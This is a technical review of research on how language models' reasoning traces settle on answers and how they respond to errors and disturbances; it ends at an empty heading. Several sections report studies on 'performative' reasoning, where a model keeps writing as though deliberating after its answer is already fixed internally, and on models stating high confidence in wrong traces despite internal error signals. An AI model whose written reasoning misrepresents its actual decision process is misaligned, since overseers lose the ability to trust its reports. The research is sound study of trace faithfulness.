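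The condition is more likely to hold when the model already favours the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.8, which the next step moves to 0.95 or 0.65. Entropy falls only on the move to 0.95, so the model becomes more certain of the correct answer. If the probability instead starts at 0.2 and moves to 0.05 or 0.35, entropy falls only on the move to 0.05, so the model becomes more certain of the wrong answer. In both cases the potential stays the same on average, so its logarithm can't rise on average, and any gains on steps that reduce entropy must come with losses on the others.

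Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training determines which case is typical. They prove that if the early parts of traces in the training data carry information about the answer, the same is true of traces from a model that matches the data closely enough. In the model's traces, this information is about the answer the model will give, which may be wrong. Training on worked solutions with correct answers, or rewarding correct answers, should tie the information to the correct answer.

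They tested sixteen models on four benchmarks, sampling 16 continuations at each of several points along a trace. For each trace they computed the correlation between answer entropy and −log pₖ(a\*). It is close to 1 when the model's certainty and the probability of the correct answer rise together, and negative when certainty rises as that probability falls. They used this correlation because testing the assumption directly at every step would have taken too much computation. The table shows average correlations for some of the models.

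| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled | reasoning | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

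Instruction tuning further trains a base model, which has learned only to predict text, on examples of following requests. It raised the correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across six pairs of models. The Qwen base models already had strong correlations on GSM8K, however, so tuning didn't create the relationship everywhere. Correlations were generally lower on MATH, the hardest benchmark, especially for smaller models.

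Two further experiments suggest that the correlation depends on both training and the text. Training the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions changed its correlation from negative to positive. Shuffling the tokens within each prefix reduced the correlation for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.02, so prefix length alone can't explain the result.

However, the correlation may partly measure accuracy. In the two-answer example, the correlation is positive when the probability of the correct answer stays above 0.5 and negative when that probability stays below 0.5. So a model that is right more often would score higher even if training had changed nothing else about its traces.

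The 600-token limit on generation may also explain the result of −0.77 for DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, and more simply than difficulty does. Reasoning models often need far more tokens than that on competition problems. Unusable outputs counted as a separate category, so a growing share of unfinished attempts would have lowered the entropy without any agreement on an answer.

### Stated confidence and fitted energies

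Confidence that a reader infers from the text may behave differently from a rollout probability. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a separate language model rate the belief expressed at the start and end of each trace. They then fitted a straight line that uses the starting belief to predict how much the belief changes. The slope should be zero for a careful reasoner, who would already have made any change that the starting belief could predict.

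The slope was often positive in forecasting questions, debates about values and judgements of research papers, meaning that models tended to strengthen whatever view they began with. On forecasting questions, a steeper slope was associated with lower accuracy. Stated uncertainty can therefore fall along a trace because the model is reinforcing its first opinion.

Another approach is to train an energy function. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) trained one on a latent reasoner's internal vectors, penalizing it whenever it failed to fall from one step to the next. The function fell at every step in 99% of chains, which the paper interprets as a contractive descent toward the answer. But a function that simply decreased with the step number, inferred from the vectors, would also fall at every step. A fall along each trajectory also doesn't show contraction, which means that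 neighbouring trajectories draw together.

### The descent that remains

For a model with suitable training, on problems within its ability, lower answer entropy tends to go with a higher probability of the correct answer. This statistical tendency can help a program decide which traces to trust, but it doesn't mean that each trace moves steadily toward the solution. On AIME-2024, more than half of every model's successful traces had a non-monotone potential curve.

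Answer entropy falls on average from every prefix, but this also falls short of what relaxation requires, because the final answer depends on the prefix. In the square-root recipe, a bad positive guess and a good one lead to the same root. From the branch with a potential of 0.1, entropy falls from 0.325 nats to zero by the time the model has answered, and nine in ten traces end at the wrong answer.

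## When and how the answer settles

Answer entropy falls on average along a trace, but we can't tell from this whether the preferred answer forms gradually, appears in one step or is there from the start. Ordinary calculations can follow any of these patterns. The square-root recipe approaches its answer gradually, multiplying 47 by 36 gives the answer only on the last line, and someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 has the answer before writing anything. The third test of the relaxation comparison requires the answer to stop changing while the model is still writing.

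### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the point where an answer settles by making the model answer after every sentence of its trace:

1. The model writes a full trace, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. The program cuts the trace after each sentence and forces an answer. It also forces one with no trace at all.
3. At each cut i, it records the model's answer and a confidence pᵢ, based on the probability of the answer's first token.
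4. It compares each forced answer with the one the model gives after the full trace, treating forms such as 3/2 and 1.5 as equal.
5. It marks the sentence with the largest gain in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, as the commitment boundary.

The researchers used three open models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic.

Every trace has a largest gain, so this definition would give a boundary even if confidence rose smoothly. But in 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest gain was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a real jump. Most confidence values were also close to either the level without a trace or the level after the full trace.

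The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Its average position on each benchmark ranged from 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for gemma-4-26B, and from 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

These figures come only from traces where reasoning changed the outcome. The researchers dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning. They also dropped those that raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, which removed most traces that ended in a wrong answer. A third filter removed traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 both begin with 4. The figures therefore can't show how often an answer is fixed from the start, or how often a model abandons a correct one.

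### The text after the boundary

After the boundary, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but forced answers almost always matched the final one. Sentences starting with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so these words don't reliably show that the answer is still changing. The researchers call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

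To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 and forced a new answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer preserved, changes before the boundary | Answer preserved, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison favours the second condition. When the program changed numbers before the boundary, it also deleted all the text after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged text. When it changed numbers after the boundary, it kept the undamaged first part, which was enough on its own to produce the answer. Still, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model did not completely ignore the later text.

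*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors at different points in a trace. The error reached the answer 33.5% of the time when it came early, 27.4% when it came in the middle and 22.5% when it came late. This decline could mean that the answer gradually settles as the trace proceeds, but a late error also has fewer steps in which to spread. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position.

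### Answers that are there from the start

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) included the easy questions that the commitment-boundary study would have dropped. They used three methods to predict a model's final answer from part of its trace. They trained an attention probe, a small classifier that combines the internal vectors of all the tokens so far; they forced the model to answer at that point; and they had a separate language model read the partial trace and report which answer, if any, it had reached. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence.

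On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, well before the reader could identify the answer. In 215 of 522 traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer throughout. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe strongly favoured option B before R1 had written anything, but R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

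On GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions are much harder, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. They improved at almost the same rate for R1, but the text still lagged somewhat for GPT-OSS. On MMLU, a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters also started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of its traces, plausibly because a smaller model has to work out answers that a large one can recall immediately.

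The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that individual answers form gradually. Many sudden jumps at different times would produce the same curve, as happened with HRM's errors on Sudoku.

#### Changes of mind

Some reversals in the reasoning text match changes inside the model. In one example, R1 had to predict what a command would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1's text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

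In the MMLU traces, Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking together made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout the trace and 4.5% otherwise. But these steps did not consistently coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after such a change as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe's prediction did. Using a different window or threshold also changed the results substantially. Frequent backtracking is therefore a sign that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that its answer is changing at that moment.

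#### Internal and written answers compared

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and written answers at every step for nine open models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal vectors, and counted the model as committed when that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal estimate had already stabilized while the model kept writing.

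A threshold of 0.3 is low, because a model split evenly between two options would pass it. However, the results were similar for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Agreement also varied widely between benchmarks. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic benchmark and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark.

Two further tests suggest that much of the text written after the estimate stabilized was not needed for the answer. Replacing the text of these later steps barely changed accuracy. Cutting the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

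### Stopping when the answer has settled

If an answer has settled, the program can stop the trace early to save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached a set confidence level, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold cut token use by 50% and kept the same share of performance.

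Researchers studying the commitment boundary trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to detect when the forced answer would match the final one. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first sentence the probe flagged preserved 89% of its accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five flagged sentences in a row preserved 98% of its accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

The same probe worked less well on ZebraLogic, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Some traces must have stopped before they could reach the correct answer. Both methods still did well overall, which is good evidence that many traces continue long after the answer stops changing.

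### Answers that form late

Other measurements place the decision near the end. In *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of finding explanations for evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 31B typically settled on an answer once, in the last fifth of the chain. GPT-5.6 Luna settled either around the first third or late, and could do either on the same question. These results come from judgements of the written chain, so a probe or forced answer might reveal an earlier decision.

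Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, examined the model's internal states and still found a late decision. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict its choice and measured the probability that a probe would score a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one. This probability was 0.664 before the reasoning, little better than the 0.631 they got from the conversation's text alone. It stayed near 0.664 for most of the trace and reached 0.976 at the end.

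On a version of the model trained to decide immediately, the same method scored 0.997 before any reasoning, so it can detect an early decision of that kind. It could still have missed a decision stored in another form, since Boppana and colleagues' linear probes stayed near chance on tasks where their attention probes succeeded. The high score at the end is also hard to interpret, because the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has just written.

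Mendi and Bent found that cutting off the reasoning changed many decisions, but that neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format, not from losing the content. Answers forced at a commitment boundary could be affected by a similar disruption.

### Available, readable and committed

A model can have access to an answer without being committed to it. Dalton tested two versions of Olmo-3 on 100 addition problems and forced them to answer at several points.

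| Reasoning supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 98–99% |
| first two-thirds | 17–22% |
| all | 89–96% |

Dalton counts a model as committed only when its forced answer is correct at a given point in the trace and at every later point. On longer sums, at most 18.8% of traces in any group met this standard by the midpoint, and at most 44.4% by 80% of the way through. Cutting the traces short may cause the low scores partway through, but by this measure an answer that is correct at the start still fails to persist. The commitment-boundary study would have dropped nearly all of these 100 problems, because the models already answered them correctly without a reasoning trace.

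Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found another way to misread a probe. They used puzzles with several named candidates and examined the internal vector just before the trace first mentioned a wrong one. They trained one probe on these vectors to predict the next name in the text and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting only the name the model is about to write.

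The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. In the conclusion, the probe identified it 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens ahead and 85.7% of the time one token ahead. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced a vector with one taken from just before a different name. The model then wrote that name next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

Despite these results, other evidence supports the finding that the answer can be present early on MMLU questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking on, a probe could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option it would mention, and could read the final answer before the trace had mentioned any option. They could not tell what caused the difference, because the model, the task and the probe had all changed. A probe reading at one moment also can't show whether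 later reasoning could change the answer.

### Answer-distribution trajectories

Both forced answers and probes usually focus on one answer at a time. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead follow the probabilities of all the answers, using 16 continuations from every sixteenth token of a trace. They measure four properties of the resulting trajectory:

- Exploration is the effective number of answers in contention, exp(Hₖ), where Hₖ is the answer entropy. Two equally likely answers count as 2.
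- Revision counts how often the leading answer changes, and how often an earlier leader returns.
- Motion adds up the changes between consecutive distributions. Each change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities. Two further measures describe how evenly the movement is spread over the trace and how directly it leads from the first distribution to the last.
- Commitment is the earliest point after which one answer keeps at least a set probability, usually 0.8, until the end.

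Suppose that the only answers are 12 and 18, and the probability of 18 rises from 0.2 to 0.9 over five checkpoints. It could do so in different ways:

| Measure | Jump | Gradual rise | Wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 18 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.375, 0.55, 0.725, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Average effective number of answers | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.74 |
| Changes of leader | 1 | 1 | 3 |
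| Total movement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Evenness (1 = equal steps) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Directness (1 = no backtracking) | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Commitment, as a fraction of the trace | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If we also know the correct answer, we can classify how each trace succeeds or fails.

| When the correct answer leads | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| throughout | stable success | stochastic miss |
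| at the end but not the start | rescue | stochastic miss |
| at the start and end, but not throughout | detour success | stochastic miss |
| at the start but not the end | fragile success | escape |
| only partway through | fragile success | failed rescue |
| never | fragile success | never discovered |

In a stochastic miss, the correct answer is the most likely at the end, but the model happens to sample another. In a fragile success, the model happens to sample the correct answer even though another is more likely. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how often these cases occur, so we can't tell from accuracy whether a model tends to keep its first answer or recover from a bad one.

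#### Why traces differ so much

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues applied these measures to sixteen models on four benchmarks. For every measure, differences between traces by the same model on the same benchmark were the largest source of variation. For the timing of commitment, they accounted for about 64% of the variance, compared with about 16% for differences between models and about 3% for differences between benchmarks. The rest came from particular combinations of model and benchmark.

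This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy questions, which a model may answer immediately, with hard ones that may need a long calculation. Random sampling can also make two traces for the same question diverge. The study sampled only one trace per question, so it can't separate these causes.

Measurement noise also adds to the variation. If an answer's true probability is 0.85, an estimate from 16 continuations will fall below 0.8 about 21% of the time. One low estimate late in a trace delays the measured commitment, even if the true probability has not changed. A difference in commitment time therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference in reasoning.

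On average, models trained to follow instructions changed their leading answer less often and committed to an answer earlier than their base versions did, and a higher sampling temperature delayed commitment.

Commitment in this sense is the point where the outcome becomes predictable. It can come much earlier than a commitment boundary, which is the point where the model can state the outcome. The long multiplication of 48,273 by 61,594 showed this gap between rollouts and forced answers.

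### Two explanations for a jump

A sudden rise in confidence fits a system moving from one basin to another. Similarly, on some Sudokus, HRM stayed near a wrong attractor for many rounds before suddenly reaching the solution. In a language model, a confident wrong answer would correspond to the first basin and the final answer to the second.

But completing a calculation produces the same kind of jump. If a model needs written steps to multiply 47 by 36, its forced answers are wrong until it writes 1692 and correct afterward. The model had no answer before it finished the calculation, so it has not left a wrong basin.

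If the jump is an escape from a wrong basin, the model should confidently give another answer for a period beforehand. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls such an answer a mid-guess and counts one when the model's confidence is above the midpoint between its confidence without a trace and with the full trace. Of 4,366 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, 2,577 (59%) contained no mid-guesses. Most of these traces therefore had no confident wrong answer to escape from, which better fits the explanation that the jump is the completion of a calculation.

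Traces with more mid-guesses were longer, with a median length of 428 tokens for none, 609 for one and 904 for two or more. On MATH-500, separate traces of the same problem also tended to share mid-guesses. For a typical pair of traces, about 71% of the guesses that appeared in either one appeared in both. The traces might be entering the same wrong attractors, or they might be calculating the same intermediate results. On one AIME problem, for example, gemma-4-26B reached its final answer by calculating 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. A forced answer partway through could be 21, which the method would count as a wrong guess even though it is a partial result of a correct calculation.

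The basin account is more plausible for logic puzzles. On ZebraLogic, confident mid-guesses made up most of the steps that did not yet give the final answer, even with a stricter threshold. A proposed arrangement of a whole puzzle is also more likely to be a real candidate answer than a number from the middle of a sum. But the model might still replace one arrangement with another by checking the clues in order, without being drawn toward either.

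An answer's stability after the boundary also has two possible explanations. In relaxation, an answer persists because the update rule corrects departures from it. In a trace, it may persist because the model has written it down and can copy it whenever a program prompts the model for it. Copying would preserve any written answer equally well, including 1702.

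## Whether errors and disturbances die out

An answer that the model copies and one that it keeps correcting toward look the same unless an error occurs. The fourth test of the relaxation comparison therefore introduces an error to see whether it fades, like the guess of 1.7 in the square-root recipe, or carries through to the answer, like the partial product 292.

### Errors that add up

Suppose that each step of a chain fails independently with probability e, and that no later step repairs the damage. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

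(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing a chain without error is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) credits similar assumptions to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose slides for a 2023 debate included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes each token based on the earlier ones.) The paper draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula, that a small gain in reliability per step allows much longer chains. If e is the error rate per step, the longest chain that succeeds with probability s has about ln s / ln(1 − e) steps. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%.

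Correction changes the picture more than reliability does. Let each step repair a wrong state with probability c. The chance that the trace is right after n steps becomes

c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) · (1 − c − e)ⁿ

The second term shrinks toward zero as the chain gets longer, so the chance levels off at c/(c + e). This requires the model to correct nearly every kind of error. If it never notices one error in ten, those errors add up as before. The table uses e = 0.01 and c = 0.2.

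| Steps | No correction | Every error can be corrected | One error in ten is never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 87% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 58% |
| 2,000 | under 0.001% | 95% | 13% |

Errors could also grow. In *Limited Reasoning Space*, Li and colleagues follow the distance between a model's hidden state and an ideal one. They assume that each step multiplies this distance by a factor ρ, while sampling adds noise of variance σ². If the reasoning can tolerate a total variance of Ψ, the longest useful chain has about

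N\* = ln(1 + Ψ(ρ² − 1)/σ²) / (2 ln ρ)

steps. With ρ = 1.05 and Ψ = 100σ², that is 25 steps. With ρ = 0.95, the variance never exceeds about 10σ² and there is no limit. Li and colleagues take ρ to be above 1 on complex tasks, and their limit follows from that choice. Distance from one ideal path is also a doubtful measure of error, since two sound solutions to the same problem can pass through very different states.

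### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

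They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong. An old error therefore didn't count against later turns, but accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share contained errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Part of the decline came from length alone, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 mostly overcame this. The rest came from earlier errors in the history. The more wrong totals a model saw in its own history, the more new mistakes it made, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes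 with more mistakes. In a relaxing process, errors would die out instead.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer to the earlier answers, and the program removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the models may have avoided the effect by not using those answers. Non-thinking models also improved when the researchers deleted the history. Neither asking models to check their answers nor ordinary chain-of-thought prompting fully solved the problem.

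In another test, the models received many words in one turn. GPT-5 could add as many as 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Without written steps, none of the large non-thinking models managed more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it made about one in every 9,750 steps. A higher error rate with some correction would give the same score, so we can't infer from the score whether GPT-5 corrected any errors.

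### Seven ways to disturb a trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, damaged traces deliberately. They took correct traces by nine open reasoning models and cut them at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their length. At each cut they changed the last step, or in one condition reworded everything written so far. The model that had written the trace then continued it eight times. The problems consisted of 600 from mathematics, 231 from science and 326 from logic.

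The main measure is the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. This share was close to 100% for most models and most interventions. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Recovering often required extra text, and the table shows the average change in trace length for three models.

| Change to the trace | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
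|---|---|---|---|
| correct step by another model | +8% | 0% | +14% |
| whole text reworded | −44% | −60% | −37% |
| random characters | +6% | +34% | +111% |
| paragraph from Wikipedia | +167% | +124% | +665% |
| wrong step | +16% | +9% | +32% |
| invented mathematical fact | +18% | +15% | +66% |
| opening of an unrelated trace | +35% | +21% | +146% |

Averaged over all models, the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by more than 200% wherever it appeared. Phi-4-reasoning-plus distorts the averages. Its traces grew to about five times their original length even after a correct step, so restarting the model partway through a trace must have caused most of the increase.

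A model could recover from a wrong step by starting the problem over, which would add 50% to the length on average across the five cuts. For seven of the nine models, a wrong step added only 9% to 20%, so these models must usually have kept most of their earlier work.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote that this was not quite right and set up the correct equation. It found the error by going back to the wording of the problem, much as the square-root recipe uses the number 2 again at each step.

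The models also withstood repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the smallest model's from 63.4% to 45.6%. If each wrong step had independently caused the same proportional loss, the smallest model's accuracy would have fallen to 10%. The problems on which it survived the first error were probably the ones it found easiest, so this result doesn't show that it got better at recovering.

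#### The role of doubt

After most interventions, the models wrote sentences such as "Wait, no." In undisturbed traces, a classifier marked 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt about what came before. The share jumped after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt are central to recovery.

Rewording gives the best support for this. It removed most of the doubting sentences, and the models then continued in the same confident style, with a rate of 7.6%. Traces became shorter for most models, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention, even though the reworded text usually had the same content. But rewording changes much more than the amount of doubt. A classifier using the model's internal vectors could tell reworded traces from original ones with up to 99.6% accuracy, so the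 models may work less well from unfamiliar prose.

The other evidence is weaker. Traces that reached the correct answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an intervention helped by 20.5 percentage points at the earliest cut when the text had gone off topic. After a wrong step, it helped by less than one point at every cut. Models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement, but the result provides no evidence that expressing doubt helps a model find a mistake in its reasoning.

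#### Early errors do more harm

Von Recum and colleagues found that early interventions did more harm than late ones. In a relaxing process, early disturbances should matter least because they have the most time to fade. A late intervention leaves most of a correct solution in the text, where the model can reuse it. That would protect the answer even if errors did not generally tend to shrink.

Recovery also depended on which model continued the text. After an intervention at the 30% mark, QwQ-32B reached the correct answer on 97% to 99% of problems, whether it was continuing its own trace or one by a weaker model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 65% to 67%, and continuing a trace by QwQ-32B instead of its own hardly helped.

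### Harder problems and the model's own errors

von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved. This makes it easier to blame failures on the interventions, but it also restricts the experiment to problems where correct answers come easily. The inserted errors were foreign as well, since another model or a program wrote them. A model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak, and the model that made an error may find it convincing.

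*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured recovery from failures that arose naturally. On MATH-500, thinking models recovered after 40.8% of detected failures, compared with 17.8% for instruction-tuned models that don't write long traces. But on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often. Even the 40.8% rate is far below the near-complete recovery from inserted errors. Much of that gap is probably because natural failures occur mostly on problems that the model finds hard.

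The wording of an error may also affect whether it persists. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, errors carried through to the answer 36.8% of the time under a method called confidence injection.

A correct answer after a disturbance doesn't prove that the model repaired anything. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the correct final answer even when an inserted error has corrupted the trace. This would count as relaxation if the model corrected the error without saying so, but not if it never used that part of the trace.

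Some models seem to encode information about their errors without using it to correct them. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict from hidden states whether a trace was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, the probe ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier given only the text. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Attempts to use the internal signal to fix the errors failed.

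The probe already scored 79% after the first reasoning step, often before any mistake could have happened, so it probably detects, in part, how difficult the question is. Still, a process that corrects errors has to use the information that it is going wrong, and in these models that information had little effect on the text.

### One flipped token

Jaca and colleagues disturbed a trace far more gently, by making a tiny random change to the vectors that represent the prompt without changing its words. The model then wrote with greedy decoding. At first it produced the same text as it did without the disturbance. The hidden states of the two traces differed slightly, and sometimes moved closer together. Eventually the model chose a different token, which became part of the input, and the traces quickly separated. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

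They interpret this as evidence of chaos. In a chaotic system, two nearby states separate at a rate proportional to e^(λt), where the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive. But exponential curves fitted their data poorly because the distance grew in jumps, so they also measured the number of tokens until the first difference.

A disturbance can produce a delay followed by a jump without growing exponentially. The changed prompt stays in the context throughout, so the disturbance can remain the same size and leave the text unchanged until two tokens are almost equally likely. If it changes the choice at one token in 1,000, the chance that two texts are still identical after 3,000 tokens is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

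A further experiment supports the idea that the prompt's lasting influence matters. Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With medium-sized windows, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed, so both runs had identical text in the window from then on and never separated. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the traces diverged after a delay.

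All the experiments on complete traces used greedy decoding and one model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They show that a trace can be this sensitive, but not how soon traces from larger models diverge or whether they do so equally often. Jaca and colleagues also measured the distance between traces, not whether the final answers changed, so their results don't show whether the answer is as sensitive as the text. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had earlier called language models chaotic, but they measured changes from layer to layer in a 14-billion-parameter model, not divergence along a written trace.

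### Rounding errors

Ordinary computers produce similar disturbances by accident. They round every result, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the representable numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each result is rounded back down to 1. The order can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions the computer processes together.

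Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of these settings. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so the texts diverged at that word. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, more than 90% of the questions had diverging texts. With the 32-bit format FP32, which rounds much more finely, only 2.2% did. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a less resource-intensive way to make outputs more similar across number formats, but it doesn't guarantee identical text.

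The effect on accuracy depended on the benchmark. In BF16, this model's accuracy across the 12 settings had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points on MATH-500 (500 questions) and 9.2 points on AIME-2024 (30 questions).

We can compare these figures with the variation expected from chance. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score across attempts is 1.3 points. With a 50% chance on each of 30 questions, it is 9.1 points. So the rounding errors may have had about the same effect as rerunning the model from the beginning.

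### Different texts, same answer

Disturbances therefore spread through the text even when they don't change the answer. If a model solves 90% of the questions in each of two runs, both runs must give the same correct answer on at least 80% of them, even if nearly all the texts differ. If there is an attractor, it must lie in the answer, because the texts diverge and show no tendency to converge again.

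Whether a disturbance changes the answer depends on the problem. When the potential is close to 1, almost any continuation ends correctly, and a small disturbance just replaces one successful trace with another. If the potential is near 0.5, the new trace may well end in a different answer. The same model can therefore look stable on MATH-500 and unstable on AIME.

Agreement alone is not evidence of attraction. People who multiply 47 by 36 by different methods all get 1692 because each does the arithmetic correctly. A test for attraction has to corrupt a step, so the experiments by von Recum and colleagues are more informative than those with rounding errors. Models pass this test when the problem is easy for them and they can detect the error by checking it against the question.

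Any such test also needs a control, because undisturbed runs can differ from each other too. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies language models that repeatedly process their own output, and adds disturbances of different sizes once the process has settled. It subtracts the rate at which undisturbed runs diverge, and checks separately whether a change lasts until the end of the run. Some of the failures in the intervention experiments may likewise have been due to chance, since a model that solved a problem once can fail it the next time.

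### Loops and cycles

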